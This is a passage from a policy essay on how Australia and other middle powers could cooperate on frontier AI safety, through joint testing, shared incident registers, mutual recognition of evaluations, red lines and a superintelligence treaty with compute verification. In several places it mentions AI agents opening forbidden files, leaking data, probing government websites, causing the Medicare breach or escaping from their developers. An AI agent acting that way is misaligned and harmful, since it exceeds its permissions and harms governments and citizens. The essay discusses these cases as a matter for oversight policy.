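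But a group of two is easy to break up. The developer could offer Canada a new data centre in return for an exemption, then leave Australia and stop searching its records. It would keep its US$161 million profit in Canada, US$58 million more than it would make by complying in both countries. In the group of five, a Canadian exemption would save it only US$2 million, because it would still have to search its records for the other four.

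The example assumes that all five governments would shut out a popular product. Businesses in each country would complain, and a developer might test the group by defying its smallest member first. OpenAI already searches its records, so for now the law would mainly require it to continue.

A company can't run this kind of search for one country only, since an agent under test in California could end up on a website anywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite a similar argument that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code follow it in every market. Joint action helps most with measures like these, because the developer has to implement them only once, however many countries ask for them.

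Governments can save money on testing too. Checking one model for one kind of very rare misbehaviour could take a fifth of the Australian AI Safety Institute's annual budget. If ten institutes each did a tenth of the runs, Australia's share would be 2 per cent of its institute's budget. But the institutes can add up their results only if they all run the same test. If Singapore counts an agent as misbehaving when it opens a forbidden file, and Japan only when it sends the file to somebody, the total won't show how often agents do either.

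### A network of testers

Australia and nine other members founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024, and have run three joint testing exercises. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the other members as Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second joint testing exercise, which checked whether models follow safety rules in different languages. In the third, held in July 2025, members tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks. They divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing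 exercise* (2025). UK AISI says the exercises are meant to improve testing methods, so they should not be expected to establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises include every member except the United States. The United States is still active in the network and hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025. By then the network had dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported. In February, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

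The network is therefore a good place to agree on how to count misbehaving agents, but it is poorly suited to organising pressure on American companies. The other nine members could still do more without the United States, as they apparently have in two rounds of tests.

### The Five Eyes and the summits

The Five Eyes countries can share secrets that the ten-member network can't, such as intelligence about who is attacking whom. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber agencies said in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. The United States, Australia's closest ally, joined in that warning, but its order against foreign users was still keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that day. Australia therefore couldn't use two of the strongest tools for defence.

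Security ministers from the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also compared lessons from their national AI crisis exercises and discussed which characteristics of a model should lead governments to examine it more closely. They set no deadline for access and no procedure for an emergency like the one in June. An agreed list of these characteristics would still be useful, because a developer would then face the same questions from all five governments.

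The international AI summits include many more countries but have required less of them over time. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Australia joined 27 other countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union in recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, Australia promised to create a safety institute and agreed with 26 other countries and the EU to work out which risks were severe enough to need common thresholds. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its final statement. Before the Delhi summit in February 2026, a petition called *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* asked Australia's delegation to press for a return to AI safety.

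Australia was slow to keep the commitment it made at the Seoul summit, and it faced only criticism for the delay. Other governments can also ignore their summit commitments without facing a more serious penalty.

The United Nations has a still broader membership, and all 193 member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the Security Council in 2025 that AI presents great dangers "if we fail to act together" (*Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate*). In New York in September 2026, Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach on the same day that AI developers addressed the Security Council about safeguards (White, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). He used the incident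 to argue for global rules (Pearlman, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026), but the UN can't make a superpower accept them.

### Proposals, from a shared form to a treaty

**Common incident reporting** would be the easiest step, and it could start with a shared report form, which would cost little. In its review of the Medicare breach, PM&C called for international cooperation on AI standards and oversight. If an agent made one failed attempt to enter a government website in each of eight countries, no single government would take much notice, but a shared register would show eight attempts by the same model in a week. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that neither California's law nor the EU's has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. The register would need tight security because a hacker could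 use it to find vulnerable websites.

**Mutual recognition of evaluations** would let a test in one country count in another. Australia's medicines regulator already relies on some assessments by trusted regulators overseas. *AI 2035* (Kim, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), written for the Menzies Research Centre, a think tank aligned with the Liberal Party, proposes something close to this for AI. An Indo-Pacific "fusion centre" in Australia would develop a certification framework that like-minded countries could adopt. The paper also proposes that the safety institute take on security. Under mutual recognition, a developer would naturally take its model to the most lenient tester, so members would need minimum requirements and the right to repeat a test they didn't trust.

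A **Five Eyes AI security group**, like the one Merchant wants Australia to lead, would be well suited to testing models for threats too sensitive to share with the wider network. But it would have little bargaining power over American developers, because it would include the United States and leave out the EU, Japan and South Korea. The ministers in Sydney did not announce one.

**Agreed prohibitions**, or "red lines", would rule out certain uses or abilities of AI everywhere. Twelve Nobel laureates and hundreds of experts called on governments to agree on enforceable ones by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments had not done so. Schwab and colleagues found that existing bans in the twenty jurisdictions they studied cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. The police can enforce a ban on using AI to make a virus only once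 somebody has tried. A ban on models that can explain how to make one would apply earlier, but it is much harder to write, because testers can't prove that a model lacks an ability and the same knowledge helps both terrorists and vaccine researchers. A workable rule might forbid companies from releasing a model with that ability unless its safeguards pass an agreed test.

The most sweeping proposal is a **treaty against superintelligence**, meaning AI far more capable than people. On the forum LessWrong, eva b concludes that most middle powers would do better to form a coalition that deters anyone, including the superpowers, from building it. One alternative is to side with a superpower and hope that it can control a technology that might kill everyone, and that it still respects their sovereignty once it has built it. The coalition's agreement would work alongside a verification scheme such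 as the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

Inspectors could find the largest training runs fairly easily. A run of 10^27 operations that finished in four months would need about 95,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, and roughly 190 MW of power. Smaller runs are harder to find. Over a year, about 3,200 such chips could reach 10^26 operations on little more than 6 MW, a fifth of the size at which Australia's draft data centre standards would start to apply. Inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory and check whether they were being used to train a model or answer users' questions. As training methods improved, inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller runs.

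The coalition would have some means of enforcement, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make things that chip factories and AI processors need. But all three depend on the United States for their defence, and they would be threatening it over a danger that its government sees differently. The reasoning about sovereignty is strong, but the countries the plan relies on most are the least free to carry it out. MIRI's verification rules could still be a useful draft for the two superpowers.

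### What Australia could bring

Australia has relevant experience in arms control. After Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984, Australia saw that uneven export controls had helped Iraq obtain the ingredients. According to The Strategist, Australia responded by convening what became the Australia Group. The members agree on lists of dangerous chemicals, organisms and equipment, and each requires export licences for them under its own law. If one member refuses a sale, the others consult it before approving an essentially identical one, so a buyer can't simply go to another member. The group has no treaty and no inspectors of its own.

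The Australia Group would be a good model for safety rules that developers might otherwise evade by moving from country to country. The model is imperfect because the group's members make many of the goods they control, whereas middle powers import frontier models. The group itself is better suited to dealing with AI's effect on biological and chemical weapons, which its members have already discussed.

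Australia also helped to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention. In March 1992, when negotiations were stuck, it presented a complete draft, and governments agreed on a final text later that year. It could do the same for a narrow agreement on AI incidents.

Australia could help Pacific countries that have very few cyber specialists. The Lowy Institute's *Pacific needs its own Five Eyes-inspired intelligence alliance* proposes an intelligence-sharing agreement between Australia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and Fiji. The proposal isn't about AI, but the four countries could use the same channel to share warnings about AI agents. If an agent broke into a Fijian government website, its developer in San Francisco might not know whom to call. An Australian contact point staffed at night could take the report and pass it to the Fijian government, if Fiji wanted this.

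In South-East Asia, Australia would do better to work with Singapore than to try to lead the region, since Singapore already helps run the joint tests and write ASEAN's guidance. Participants quoted in the Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) hoped that Australia would lead on AI governance in the Indo-Pacific and endorse the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty may be worthwhile, but Schwab and colleagues note that no South-East Asian country helped negotiate it. Australia will also find it easier to recommend its standards to its neighbours once its parliament has passed them.

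### Does cooperation have to wait for a disaster?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that there will be much progress on AI governance before a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, their March paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its own companies by treaty and that China can't accept outsiders inspecting its model weights. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology, so they are less keen on strict rules. Companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. A serious failure, such as AI systems freezing the financial markets, could leave countries worse off doing nothing than cooperating.

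There is some historical support for their view. Chernobyl led to international rules on nuclear safety, the 2008 financial crisis led to tougher rules for banks, and the Australia Group began after an atrocity. But governments have sometimes acted sooner, as in 1967, when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there. That was easier than limiting AI would be, because neither superpower badly wanted such weapons, whereas today's superpowers both want better AI.

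Wilkinson and colleagues accept that countries can already cooperate in narrow areas. They found that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions. They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, set up direct lines between officials in different countries, and give AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, which Australia's institute lacks. A country should make most of these preparations even if it thinks their account of history is too gloomy, because they would also help in small incidents.

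The Medicare breach, which Services Australia treated as an ordinary software flaw, also supports their point that the response to an incident depends on how officials first describe it. If ten countries made the same mistake at once, they could use up the short period in which governments are willing to cooperate. The larger weakness of a plan that relies on a crisis is that the first one might be too severe to recover from.

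### Loyal to whom?

At an event in Ottawa in June, AI policy advisers called for a coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to set limits on AI. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) quotes an unnamed advocate who described concern that the US government is not a "reliable, good-faith actor". Australia wants US help with submarines and access to AI models, so it can't easily join a group founded on that belief. It could more easily join one that had a routine purpose, such as agreeing on a form for reporting AI incidents, and that was open to the US.

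The allies are also competing with each other. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* reports that Britain has been lobbying for access to future models through a list of approved countries. It recommends that Australia also argue for priority access for trusted allies. If Washington grants places one country at a time, each country will be reluctant to risk its own place to help the others.

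Countries also want different things from AI. South Korea wants to sell memory chips, the Emirates want to host data centres, and many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its risks. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) makes a case for national "sovereign AI" strategies, which could leave less money for joint projects. A coalition of all these countries would probably agree on very little, but a few governments with similar worries could agree on a reporting rule and let others join later.

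### What Washington and Beijing leave to others

On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

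If the audits are rigorous, middle powers will have less reason to pay for their own checks on how these companies manage risk. But voluntary commitments can lapse, and the auditors are unlikely to look for problems specific to Australia. Middle powers could jointly ask to see the audit reports. They could also write the same commitments into their own laws, which would cost the companies little extra and be hard for the US government to call unreasonable. Australia plans to legislate early in 2027, just after the American standards are due.

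The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. After a summit in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). This may be more than Wilkinson and colleagues expected in March, but it is still far from the enforceable agreement they thought impossible.

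Only the American and Chinese governments could limit frontier development by agreement, so their talks improve the chances of a treaty more than a coalition of middle powers could. Middle powers could offer them inspectors, testing methods and a neutral place to meet. Middle powers should also ask for warnings from the incident channel, since an agent that escapes from an American or Chinese company may reach networks in other countries.

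The two superpowers might also reach an agreement that suits them but harms other countries. For example, if they banned companies from publishing powerful open-weight models, the world might be safer from terrorists, but Australian hospitals and banks would lose their best source of new backup models. A joint request from middle powers to be consulted before such an agreement would have more influence than a request from Australia alone.
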